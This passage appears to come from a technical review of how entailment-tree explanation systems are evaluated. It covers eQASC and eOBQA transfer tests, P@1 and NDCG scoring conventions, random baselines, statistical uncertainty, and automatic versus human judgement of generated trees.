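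For 84% of the chains, at least two of the three workers chose the same category. Jhamtani and Clark counted the other 16% as invalid, which is about 15,800 chains, or more than a fifth of the 72,833 labelled invalid. At most one worker can have judged such a chain valid, but the other two may have thought that a single fact was enough. The rule suits a developer who wants to show users only safe explanations. In a transfer test, however, some of a system's apparent errors will be cases on which people also disagreed.

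### Why eOBQA has so few valid chains

Jhamtani and Clark built eOBQA from the 500 test questions in OpenBookQA. Crowdworkers wrote these questions by combining a science fact they were given with common knowledge (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*). For example, a worker used the fact "Metal is a thermal conductor" to write a question about which of four objects would let the most heat through. The answer is a steel spoon in a cafeteria. Workers had to revise any question that a search-based program or a word-association program could answer. The top three sentences from a search also had to be insufficient to answer the question.

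OpenBookQA's questions were designed to be hard for keyword search, which Jhamtani and Clark used to find explanations for them. They searched QASC's sentences, kept the top two chains for each question and collected labels in the same way as for eQASC. Only 9.5% of the 998 chains (about 95) were valid, compared with 24% in eQASC's test set.

### Turning chains into one-step trees

A system trained on entailment trees can't use these datasets directly. *METGEN* describes a conversion that Chen and colleagues later followed. A program rewrites the question and answer as a hypothesis, and each candidate chain becomes a tree whose three nodes are two facts and the hypothesis. The facts from a question's chains form the pool that the system reads. Developers then drop every question with no valid chain, which raises scores because no system could have succeeded on those questions.

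| | eQASC test set | eOBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before filtering | 920 | 500 |
| Labelled chains | 9,141 | 998 |
| Valid chains | 2,210 | About 95 |
| Answerable questions | 677 | 79 |
| Share of questions kept | 74% | 16% |
| Valid chains per answerable question | About 3.3 | About 1.2 |

*METGEN* counts 22 fewer answerable eQASC questions than the total of about 699 implied by Jhamtani and Clark's figure of 76%, and it does not explain the difference. The loss of questions from eOBQA matters more. The 79 that remain are those for which keyword search succeeded despite the effort to defeat it, so they are a poor sample of OpenBookQA. With so few questions, each one changes the score by 1.3 percentage points.

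The pool for an eQASC question has about ten facts, some of which belong to no valid chain. The developers therefore reuse the model from Task 2, which learned to pick facts from among distractors, without further training. For eOBQA, *METGEN* reports a pool of about four facts, while Chen and colleagues report three. Both are possible, since two chains contain four different facts, or three if they share one.

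METGEN's test may not be strictly "zero-shot". The system first discards facts that score below a threshold, which its developers set on "the development split". If they meant eQASC's development questions, they used target labels to choose it. Tuning a single threshold is far less than training on the target dataset, but a strict zero-shot test would set it using only EntailmentBank's development trees.

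The automatic rewriting also introduces errors. For the question "What do octopuses use ink to hide from?" and the answer "sharks", the program produced "Octopuses do use sharks ink to hide from", which no facts could support. The crowdworkers judged the chains against the original question, so a chain can be correctly labelled "valid" and still fail to support the hypothesis given to the system.

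Jhamtani and Clark examined 100 of the worst errors by one of their models and traced about 25 to faulty hypotheses. Because they picked extreme errors, the rate across the whole dataset is probably much lower. Their models scored about the same on development questions when they placed the answer after the question instead of using a hypothesis. That is an easy fix for a model trained on eQASC, but a model trained on EntailmentBank has learned from hypotheses that people wrote as complete sentences.

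### What a one-step test leaves out

Every converted tree has a single step, compared with an average of 3.2 in EntailmentBank, so a system never has to build on an intermediate conclusion or decide when to stop.

An error analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests how many errors a one-step test misses. They examined 50 of SEER's Task 2 trees that the benchmark had marked wrong. Nine stopped too early, five had a faulty intermediate conclusion despite the right facts and steps, and four used all the right facts in the wrong combination. A one-step test cannot expose any of these 18 errors. Another 27 trees involved a wrong choice of premises, which eQASC and eOBQA do test. The remaining five trees were actually valid.

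The conversion also changes which parts of a system are tested. On eQASC, METGEN's controller scores the candidate pairs and picks the highest, and the modules that write conclusions play no part in the ranking. EntailmentWriter normally writes trees, so METGEN's developers instead scored each pair by the probability the model assigned to the string that names it, such as "sent1 & sent2". Dalvi and colleagues had earlier let EntailmentWriter generate a tree for eQASC and compared it with the closest valid chain. The two sets of results are therefore not comparable, even though the system and the dataset have the same names.

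Fewer steps do not make each step easier. Dalvi and colleagues describe eQASC's inferences as coarse and their own as fine. eQASC's facts are also rougher, since they include web text such as "Earthquakes Earthquakes are very deadly," while WorldTree's are handwritten in plain, regular sentences. Ranking eQASC's chains well is evidence that a system can handle this change in style, but not that it can build a longer explanation in the new style.

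### How new the facts and questions are

The targets are less independent of EntailmentBank than they appear. EntailmentBank's corpus consists of the second version of WorldTree plus facts that the annotators added. All 1,326 core facts in OpenBookQA also come from WorldTree. Mihaylov and colleagues started with 2,287 facts labelled in WorldTree as central to an explanation, and kept those general enough to apply to several situations.

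QASC has a weaker link to WorldTree, which supplied 356 (38%) of its 928 seed facts. Another 123 come from an extension to middle-school science that Khot and colleagues wrote with WorldTree's annotation protocol, and the remaining 449 come from CK-12, an educational publisher. The 920 test questions are based on only 103 seed facts, about nine questions per fact. If those seeds follow the overall mix, about 40 of them are from WorldTree. Having so few seeds also makes the 677 answerable questions less varied than one would expect from a set of that size.

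These figures show a common source, but not how many sentences match exactly. WorldTree's tables were revised during the work, so the second version may word some facts differently. A shared seed fact may also be missing from the candidate chains, because the search could have found other sentences. In a sample of 100 OpenBookQA questions, 21 did not need the core fact the worker had started from.

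WorldTreeQA and EntailmentBank overlap almost completely in their facts but share no questions. Both datasets draw on ARC, a pool of 7,787 school exam questions. WorldTree's second version has 1,670 test questions, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), and Hong and colleagues used 1,664. If EntailmentBank's 1,840 questions had been drawn at random from the full pool, they would have included about 395 of those test questions. Dalvi and colleagues probably drew from WorldTree's other questions, which would have kept the test questions out of EntailmentBank.

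New questions can still depend on facts used in training. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) found that the average fact in their corpus appears in 2.9 explanations, and the most common, "an animal is a kind of organism", appears in 89. They estimated that with 500 explanations, about 80% of questions would share at least one fact with another question, and that sharing two facts would require about 2,500 explanations. EntailmentBank's 1,313 training trees fall between those numbers, so most WorldTreeQA questions probably need at least one fact that appears in a training tree.

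Systems learn which facts tend to be useful, so if the source and target share facts, they could favour familiar sentences whether or not those sentences support the hypothesis. The shared facts do not reveal the answers to new questions, however, and a pretrained model may have learned them already. Jansen and colleagues also required every fact in a WorldTree explanation to share a word with the question, the answer or another fact, and eQASC's search has a similar requirement. A preference for overlapping words would therefore carry over from source to target.

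### Measuring the overlap

Developers can measure how much a target repeats the source with a short procedure:

1. Collect the hypotheses and facts from the 1,313 training trees, and the hypotheses and valid chains from the target. Keep the rest of EntailmentBank's corpus in a separate list, since the system may never have trained on it.
2. Convert the text to lower case, remove punctuation and words such as "is" and "for", and reduce related forms such as "produces" and "producing" to one. Count exact matches, with questions and facts in separate tallies.
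3. For near matches, divide the number of words that two sentences share by the number of different words in both. Then read a sample of the closest pairs, because this measure is crude. "Wind is used for producing electricity" scores 0.4 against "Wind can generate electricity", which means nearly the same. It scores 0.6 against "Wind is used for producing sound", which is a different fact.
4. For each target question, record whether its best-matching valid chain has zero, one or two facts in common with the training trees. For eQASC, also record the seed fact, and treat questions with the same seed as a group when estimating uncertainty.
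5. Report the transfer score separately for each level of overlap, alongside the score of the retrieval baseline on the same questions. If the system's lead over the baseline disappears when no facts match, familiar facts may account for much of the transfer. If the lead remains, they are a less likely explanation, although target questions in the model's pretraining text would need a separate check.

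## Ranking candidate explanations with precision at one and NDCG

In the ranking tests on eQASC and eOBQA, a system orders each question's candidate chains rather than writing an explanation, and two scores summarise the result. Precision at one (P@1) depends only on the chain ranked first, while normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) depends on the position of every valid chain. Both scores are easy to misread because papers differ in how they treat questions without a valid chain, and because even a random order scores well on a short list.

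### From a model's output to a ranking

Any system that assigns a number to each candidate can produce a ranking, and the systems tested so far do this in three ways.

Jhamtani and Clark fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model with about 110 million parameters, as a classifier. It takes the two facts and the hypothesis as input and outputs the probability that the chain is valid.

METGEN's controller converts each fact into a list of numbers. A small network takes the numbers for two facts and outputs a score for combining them. The program then rescales the scores of all possible steps to add up to 1, without changing their order.

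For EntailmentWriter, *METGEN* scores each step by the inverse perplexity of the string that names it, such as "sent1 & sent2". Perplexity measures how low a probability a model gives a piece of text, and its inverse is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each part. For example, if a string has three parts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.18 and the string's score is the cube root, 0.56. A rival string with the same first two probabilities but 0.1 for the last part scores 0.36 and ranks lower.

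The classifier learned to predict crowdworkers' verdicts, while EntailmentWriter's score reflects how likely it is to write a particular step when building a tree. P@1 and NDCG use only the order of the chains, so the difference in scale doesn't affect them. But they also ignore how confident the system is, so a chain with a 2% probability of being valid still ranks first if every other chain has 1%.

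### The two definitions

P@1 is the share of questions for which the top-ranked candidate is valid. For a single question it is either 1 or 0.

For NDCG, let y_i be 1 if the candidate at rank i is valid and 0 if it is not. With N candidates, the score for one question is

NDCG = (1/Z) × Σ y_i / log₂(i + 1), summed from i = 1 to N

where Z is the largest value that the sum could have for that question, reached when every valid chain stands above every invalid one. A valid chain therefore earns 1 in first place, 0.631 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.289 in tenth. The published score is the average over questions.

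For a question with ten candidate chains, three of them valid, the best possible sum is 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. Ranking A puts one valid chain first and the other two last. Ranking B puts an invalid chain first, followed by all three valid ones.

| | Ranks of the valid chains | Sum | NDCG | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 1, 9, 10 | 1 + 0.301 + 0.289 = 1.590 | 0.746 | 1 |
| Ranking B | 2, 3, 4 | 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 = 1.562 | 0.733 | 0 |

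Suppose three of ten candidate chains are valid. Ranking A places them at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and ranking B places them at ranks 2, 3 and 4. A scores higher on both precision at one and NDCG, although many people would call B the better ranking. Since A is the worst possible order with a valid chain first and B is the best possible order without one, any ranking with a valid chain first will have a higher NDCG than any ranking without one. This no longer holds when four of the ten chains are valid. Placing them at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10 gives an NDCG of 0.744, while placing them at ranks 2 to 5 gives 0.761.

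### Questions with no valid chain

For about 24% of eQASC's test questions, the search found no valid chain, so no ranking can succeed. Jhamtani and Clark keep these questions and score them 0 on both measures, which limits a perfect system to 0.76. *METGEN* drops them, as do Chen and colleagues, so a perfect system scores 1.

To convert a score from the first convention to the second, divide it by 0.76:

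| Ranking method on eQASC | P@1, all questions | P@1, answerable only | NDCG, all questions | NDCG, answerable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval baseline | 0.47 | about 0.62 | 0.60 | about 0.79 |
| Trained BERT classifier | 0.55 | about 0.72 | 0.65 | about 0.86 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |

The conversion is approximate because the later papers use 677 questions, 22 fewer than the 76% implies. The retrieval baseline was right on about 432 questions, so its P@1 on the later set is between 0.61, if it was right on all 22 missing questions, and 0.64, if it was wrong on all of them. The same calculation gives the classifier a P@1 between 0.71 and 0.75.

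The difference between conventions is large enough to reverse a conclusion. METGEN's P@1 of 0.56 is below the retrieval baseline's converted score of 0.62, but above its unconverted score of 0.47. NDCG has the same problem. Jhamtani and Clark's online leaderboard for eQASC lists a single entry at 64%, which matches the convention that counts unanswerable questions as 0 and converts to about 84%.

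Jhamtani and Clark also tried removing the limit by adding the explanation that the question's writer had in mind to every list that lacked it. The P@1 of one version of their classifier rose from 0.54 to 0.82. The original 0.54 is equivalent to 0.71 on answerable questions, so only about 11 of the 28 points are an improvement on those questions. Some of the 11 probably come from the added explanation giving the classifier another correct choice in lists that already had one.

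The conventions agree on eOBQA, where Jhamtani and Clark also report P@1 for answerable questions only. Scores are therefore comparable across papers, but they overstate how often a user would see a valid chain ranked first. A system with a P@1 of 0.75 on the 79 answerable questions ranks a valid chain first for about 59 of them, or 12% of the original 500. On the other 421, its top-ranked chain is always invalid, and declining to offer a chain would not improve its P@1 or NDCG.

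### What a random order would score

The published tables have no row for random order, but the dataset counts are enough to work one out.

If a question's ten candidates are ranked at random, the expected precision at one is the number of valid chains divided by ten. For NDCG, each valid chain contributes an average of 0.454, the mean of the ten rank discounts. With three valid chains, the expected NDCG is 3 × 0.454 / 2.131 = 0.64, where 2.131 is the sum of the first three discounts.

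| Valid chains among ten | Random P@1 | Random NDCG | Lowest possible NDCG | Highest NDCG with an invalid chain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Answerable eQASC questions average about 3.2 valid chains among slightly fewer than ten candidates, so ranking the candidates at random gives a P@1 of about 0.32. Random NDCG also depends on how the valid chains are distributed across questions. It is between about 0.59 and 0.66, and would reach the upper bound if every question had about the same number of valid chains. An NDCG of 0.73 on eQASC is therefore only about 0.07 to 0.14 above random.

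NDCG can be high even for a poor ranking because its discount is slow, and the last of ten places still gets a weight of 0.289. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that as lists grow without limit, standard NDCG tends to 1 for every ranking method. It also proves that NDCG can still consistently distinguish substantially different methods, so the score remains useful for comparisons even though its absolute value is misleading.

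eOBQA has 998 chains for 500 questions, so nearly every question has exactly two candidates. If the 79 answerable questions have 95 valid chains in total, with at most two each, then 16 questions have two valid chains and 63 have one.

Any ranking succeeds on the 16 questions, and a random order succeeds on half of the other 63, on average. Random P@1 is therefore (16 + 31.5) / 79 = 0.60. For NDCG, the 16 questions score 1, and each of the other 63 scores either 1 or 0.631, which averages 0.815 under random ordering, so random NDCG is (16 + 63 × 0.815) / 79 = 0.85.

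The retrieval baseline's P@1 on eOBQA is 0.70, or 55 questions right. A random order would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, so the search engine's order is only a little better than chance. On eQASC it is far better than chance, at about 0.62 against 0.32. The weaker result on eOBQA may be partly because OpenBookQA's designers tried to defeat keyword search. The short list also matters, because its two candidates were already the search engine's top two results.

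Jhamtani and Clark's results also look inconsistent when compared with chance levels. Their baseline that relies on a question-answering model's confidence has an NDCG that converts to about 0.64, the same as a random order. But its P@1 is 0.47, which matches the retrieval baseline's and is about twice the chance level under that convention. A ranking with that P@1 and a random order below first place should have an NDCG of about 0.73. The P@1 figure may be a copying error.

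### Checking published scores

With two candidates, P@1 determines NDCG exactly. There are only three cases for an answerable question:

- If both chains are valid, P@1 is 1 and NDCG is 1.
- If one is valid and comes first, P@1 is 1 and NDCG is 1.
- If one is valid and comes second, P@1 is 0 and NDCG is 1/log₂3 = 0.631.

A success therefore always earns 1 and a failure always earns 0.631. Averaging over questions gives

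NDCG = P@1 + 0.631 × (1 − P@1)

On eOBQA, NDCG adds no information to P@1, because P@1 determines it. NDCG also shrinks the differences between systems, since a ten-point difference in P@1 becomes a 3.7-point difference in NDCG. The lowest possible NDCG is about 0.71, which a system gets if it fails on all 63 questions where failure is possible.

The formula can also be used to check published tables. *METGEN* and Chen and colleagues together report six pairs of scores for eOBQA. Four fit the formula to within a point, which supports the count of two candidates per question. The other two, for GPT-4 and SEER, are off by about three points in opposite directions and would nearly fit if their NDCG values were swapped. This suggests, but does not prove, an error in the table.

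Even the four good fits are not exact. Rounding can't explain this, and neither can averaging over several runs, because the formula still holds for averages. The P@1 values have a similar problem. Each should correspond to a whole number of questions out of 79, but only one of the six published values does, the 72.15% (57 questions) for the EntailmentWriter version that writes one step at a time. Averaging over two or three runs would not produce the other five. The evaluation may have given partial credit for ties, or used a slightly different set of questions.

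With ten candidates, P@1 does not determine NDCG exactly, but it does set an upper limit. If each question has three valid chains, NDCG cannot exceed P@1 + 0.733 × (1 − P@1), the score of a system whose only mistakes are in first place. The published eQASC scores of GPT-4 and SEER are slightly above this limit. They could be right if the first-place mistakes fell mainly on questions with more than three valid chains and the rest of the order was almost perfect. It seems more likely that Chen and colleagues computed NDCG differently or from different candidate lists, so it is safest to leave their eQASC NDCG scores out of comparisons with other papers.

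### How much a score could vary

The test questions are a sample, and another sample of similar questions would give a different score. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

| Test set | Questions | Example P@1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| eOBQA | 79 | 0.72 | about 10 points either way |
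| eQASC | 677 | 0.56 | about 4 points either way |

This formula assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is often wrong for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts the centre and width for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. For 57 correct out of 79, the simple interval is 0.62 to 0.82 and the Wilson interval is 0.61 to 0.81. The correction is small here but matters more for scores near 0 or 1, such as 79 out of 79, where the simple interval has zero width.

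eQASC needs a second correction because many of its questions share a seed fact, and a system that handles one question about a seed may well handle the others. With about 6.6 answerable questions per seed, a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group would widen the interval by about a quarter, to nearly five points either way. The true correlation is unknown without results for each question.

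The system is another source of variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different outputs for the same question. Wang also counts the effects of retraining with a different random seed as prediction noise. Averaging over several runs, as METGEN's developers did with three, reduces prediction noise but not the data noise from having only 79 questions.

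### Comparing two systems

Overlapping intervals don't show that two systems are equally good. The intervals allow for the possibility that one system got an easier set of questions, but both systems answered the same ones. A paired test removes that source of variation by comparing them question by question. If A and B are the two systems' scores on a question, the variance of the difference is

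Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When both systems tend to succeed on the same questions, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy than it would be with separate sets of questions. Wang gives an example with 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach the 5% significance level, and a typical paired comparison needs 8.

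For P@1, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where exactly one system was right. Suppose that system A gets 61 of eOBQA's 79 questions right and system B gets 55. These totals are compatible with very different results:

| Only A right | Only B right | Lead | Probability of a split at least this uneven if the systems are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
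| 15 | 9 | 6 | 0.31 |

In the first row, A succeeds wherever B does and on six more questions, which would be unusual for two equally good systems. In the second row, the systems disagree on 24 questions, and a split of 15 to 9 could easily be luck. The test is equivalent to calculating how often a fair coin would land so unevenly.

NDCG can fall between 0 and 1, so McNemar's test does not apply to it in general, but a paired permutation test does. The permutation test computes the difference in NDCG for each question, flips the sign of each difference at random thousands of times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. On eOBQA this would repeat the test on P@1, because each difference in NDCG is 0.369 times the difference in P@1. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that runs both tests from a table of results for each question.

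Papers on entailment trees usually publish only totals, so readers can't run either test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers report the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between systems' scores. When those are missing, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two language models is about the same as that of one model's score. By that rule, a lead needs to be about ten points on eOBQA and four on eQASC before readers should take it seriously. Wang's measurements come from recent large models, so the rule is only a rough guide for systems built on T5.

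### What the scores miss

P@1 depends only on the top-ranked explanation. It suits cases where a user will see one explanation, but it does not distinguish a system that found all three valid chains from one that found a single chain by luck. NDCG captures some of this difference, but its scale is hard to interpret. Under both metrics, a chain that omits one obvious premise counts as 0, the same as a chain about the wrong animal.

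Both scores also cover only the listed candidates. The ten or so facts supplied with an eQASC question can form about 45 pairs, but crowdworkers judged only about ten of those pairs, and some of the others may be valid. A ranking test leaves out the unjudged pairs, so they can't affect a system's score. The missing judgements matter more when a system builds its own tree from the same facts, and Dalvi and colleagues warn that their test of this kind may have missed good outputs for that reason.

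*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* measures how much missing labels can distort a ranking. The task was to rank WorldTree's facts by their relevance to a question, but the original labels marked only the facts in one explanation, about six per question. Three experienced science teachers rated a shortlist of facts for each question and found about 18 additional relevant ones per question. The study then scored three models with mean average precision, another measure of how highly relevant items are ranked.

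| Model | Original labels | Facts that teachers rated important or core |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.49 | 0.63 |

TFR-BERT ranked last of the three models under the original labels but first under the teachers' ratings, partly because it was trained on those ratings while the other two were trained on the original explanations. Still, the reversal shows that incomplete labels can change the order of systems as well as lower their scores. eQASC is less affected by this problem because every candidate in its lists has a label.

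## Judging explanations that the system writes itself

When a system writes its own tree instead of ranking labelled candidates, developers have no labels to look up. They can compare the tree with one an annotator built, or ask people or another model to judge it. Comparison takes little effort and is repeatable, but it measures only how closely the tree resembles one annotator's.

### Matching a tree to the annotated one

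EntailmentBank's scoring program first matches the generated conclusions to the annotated ones. Because the wording may differ, the program compares the facts beneath each conclusion using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of facts beneath both conclusions divided by the number beneath either. For example, a generated conclusion that rests on facts 1, 2 and 4 has a similarity of 2/3 to an annotated conclusion that rests on facts 1 and 2, and 1/5 to one that rests on facts 4, 5 and 6. The program pairs each generated conclusion with the most similar annotated one, or with a blank if it shares no facts with any of them.

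The program then scores three parts of the tree:

- Leaves: the facts that the tree uses.
- Steps: a step is correct only if it has exactly the same inputs as an annotated step.
- Intermediate conclusions: a conclusion is correct if BLEURT rates its similarity to its annotated partner above 0.28.

Each part gets an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of generated items that are correct) with recall (the share of annotated items that the system found):

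F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a tree uses four facts, and three of them are among the five in the annotated tree, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Overall AllCorrect requires an F1 of 1 on all three parts. Dalvi and colleagues report these percentages for the 11-billion-parameter EntailmentWriter:

| | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Intermediate F1 | Overall AllCorrect |
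|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (right facts supplied) | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| Task 2 (with distractors) | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| Task 3 (whole corpus) | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

Many trees can be flawed even when F1 is high. On Task 2, the leaf F1 is 89.1%, but only 48.8% of the trees use exactly the right facts.

BLEURT also makes errors. On 300 hand-scored examples, it had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, so it rejected about one in eight correct conclusions and accepted one in five wrong ones. If those errors are independent, a tree with three correct new conclusions has a 68% chance (0.88³) of getting credit for all three.

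### Valid trees that score zero

One of the trees in *METGEN* explains why a full moon is the moon phase that occurs after a waxing gibbous. The annotator reached this hypothesis in one step from three facts:

1. A full moon occurs after a waxing gibbous moon.
2. A full moon is a kind of phase of the moon.
3. A waxing gibbous is a kind of phase of the moon.

METGEN combines only two sentences at a time. It first joined facts 2 and 3 to conclude that both are phases of the moon, then joined that conclusion with fact 1 to reach the hypothesis. Both steps are valid, and the tree uses the right three facts, so its leaf score is 100%. But the annotated step has facts 1, 2 and 3 as its inputs, and neither generated step does, so the step score and Overall AllCorrect are both 0.

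Dalvi and colleagues estimated the size of this error by manually rating 50 randomly chosen Task 1 trees. They judged 29 of them (58%) valid, whereas the automatic score for the task was about 35%. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval around the human figure runs from about 44% to 71%, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

A second check suggests that the error also differs between systems. METGEN's developers asked three students to rate the trees that three systems of similar size wrote for 100 test questions.

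| System | Task 1, automatic | Task 1, human | Task 2, automatic | Task 2, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter (T5-large) | 35% | 46% | 21% | 26% |
| EntailmentWriter, one step at a time | 35% | 47% | 25% | 35% |
| METGEN, single-model version | 36% | 53% | 27% | 39% |

METGEN leads by one point on Task 1 in the automatic scores, and by six or seven points in the students' judgements. This difference would be expected if the automatic score penalises METGEN for splitting three-premise steps. Developers can't correct the automatic scores by adding a fixed number of points to each, because METGEN's lead would still be one point.

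### Invalid steps that earn full marks

The score for intermediate conclusions can also be too high. *METGEN* describes a tree that combines a relevant fact with a distractor and draws a conclusion that does not follow from them. The step score is 0, but the intermediate score is 100%. The scoring program pairs the bad conclusion with the annotated hypothesis because their BLEURT similarity score is high enough. It then pairs the generated tree's hypothesis with the same annotated hypothesis, which is identical because the system received it as input. The program does not penalise the double match.

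The program never checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It also gives credit for the hypothesis in every tree, which helps explain why EntailmentWriter scored 35.9% for intermediate conclusions on Task 3 but only 7.4% for steps. Overall AllCorrect largely avoids this problem because the steps must match too.

The original scoring code also had an error that made it ignore annotated conclusions the system had left out. In the first published results, EntailmentWriter got every intermediate conclusion right in 52.9% of Task 1 trees. The revised figure is 38.5%. Overall AllCorrect fell only from 35.6% to 35.3%.

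The students checked the inferences themselves by sorting sampled Task 2 steps as valid, unsupported, repeating a premise, or missing a premise. 38% of EntailmentWriter's steps were valid, compared with 70% of METGEN's. Steps missing a premise made up 17% of EntailmentWriter's sample and 2% of METGEN's, probably because METGEN's modules receive only the premises of the current step and cannot use other facts.

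### Right answers with invalid explanations

A system that answers well may still explain badly. Hong and colleagues compared FAME and Entailer with two OpenAI models from 2022, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT. Each system chose an answer and wrote a tree to explain it. For 50 questions, three students judged whether the facts in the explanation were true, whether each step was valid, and whether the conclusion supported the chosen answer, even if that answer was wrong. A step that only repeats a premise counts as invalid. An explanation is wholly valid only if it meets all three criteria.

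| System | Answers correct | Facts true | Steps valid | Conclusion supports answer | Explanation wholly valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 86% | 100% | 23.2% | 72% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 92% | 100% | 38.3% | 52% | 14% |
| Entailer (T5-large) | 53.1% | 72.8% | 48.0% | 82% | 24% |
| FAME | 67.1% | 100% | 66.0% | 82% | 46% |

ChatGPT gave the most correct answers but only 7 wholly valid explanations out of 50, compared with 23 for FAME. The 95% intervals, 7% to 26% and 33% to 60%, do not overlap. Entailer, which writes its own facts, is the only system with false facts.

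The comparison favours FAME and Entailer in one respect, because both were trained on EntailmentBank's trees. GPT-3 had only six worked examples in its prompt, and ChatGPT had only a description of the task. Some of the invalid steps that GPT-3 and ChatGPT produced may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have helped. The result still shows that answer accuracy isn't a reliable measure of an explanation's validity, whether or not the explanation reflects how the system reached its answer.

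### What newer models do

Models from 2025 do much better on at least some tasks. *Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025) tested whether models could reason from a student's misconception about a program to a contradiction. An attempt counted as valid only if every step was valid. GPT-5's attempts were valid 85% to 91% of the time. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was 62.6% without its reasoning mode and about 79% with it.

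Scores for whole explanations depend heavily on length. If a fraction p of steps is valid and errors are independent, an explanation with n steps is wholly valid with probability pⁿ. Haiku's explanations averaged 8.6 steps and 62.6% of them were wholly valid, which corresponds to about 95% of steps being valid. The best GPT-5 setting averaged 5.6 steps and scored 91.1%, which corresponds to about 98%. The two systems therefore differ by three or four percentage points per step, but by nearly 30 per explanation.

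Valid explanations are still much rarer on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports human labels for each step in 200 solutions that leading models wrote to open-ended mathematics problems. Of the 1,860 steps, 58% were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Models still sometimes reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found such cases in GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, using a hand-checked set of difficult problems. For one problem, Claude found the correct pair of numbers by trial, tried a few others without success, and concluded that the pair was unique, although a few failed attempts do not prove uniqueness.

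None of these studies used entailment trees or school science, so they do not directly update the table above. But GPT-5's results on student code suggest that a current model would get far more than 14% of short science explanations right.

### What raters should count as valid

Human ratings depend on the instructions raters receive. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* separates two properties that a single rating can conflate. Relevance is the share of facts that bear on the question, and completeness means that the facts form a chain from question to answer without significant gaps. An explanation can have one without the other, for example if every fact it includes is relevant but the central fact is missing.

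The study's science teachers rated each fact as irrelevant, extra detail, important or core. Even after substantial training, two teachers gave the same rating only 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. In 88% of disagreements, the ratings differed by a single grade. Part of the disagreement was about taste, because some teachers wanted fuller explanations than others.

The study then compared automatic and human scores for three systems on 50 questions. The automatic method counted an explanation as complete if it contained every important fact from the annotated explanation.

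| System | Complete, automatic | Complete, human |
|---|---|---|
| T5 model that writes facts | 10% | 44% |
| TFR-BERT, which ranks facts | 36% | 72% |
| Schema system, which fills in templates | 21% | 44% |

The schema system appears twice as good as the T5 model under automatic scoring, but people judged them equal. One generated explanation of why clearing trees causes soil erosion shared no facts with the annotated one. It stated that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation, and many readers would find this explanation just as convincing.

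Completeness judgements cover a collection of facts as a whole, but each step in a tree must also be valid. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* breaks the judgement of each step into smaller questions. Under its protocol, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), raters score every premise from 1 to 5 for relevance, redundancy and, in science questions, truth. They then score whether the premises together are sufficient for the hypothesis, using more than 30 conditions. For instance, if any premise scores 3 or less, sufficiency can score at most 4.

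In one example, the hypothesis is that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The system proposes as premises that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they don't show that erosion widened this canyon, and the third adds little. The step scores 2 out of 5 for sufficiency and fails.

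Raters who used this protocol agreed on 79% of items, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier collections with vaguer instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 in the earlier collections. The raters were four of the paper's authors, who had developed the conditions together, so outside raters might agree less.

Only 27% of about 1,000 steps from ChatGPT and GPT-4 passed. The sample deliberately included arguments for wrong answers, so this figure does not estimate how often these models explain correct answers well. More usefully, 49% of the steps had an irrelevant premise and 36% had a redundant one.

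### Language models as judges

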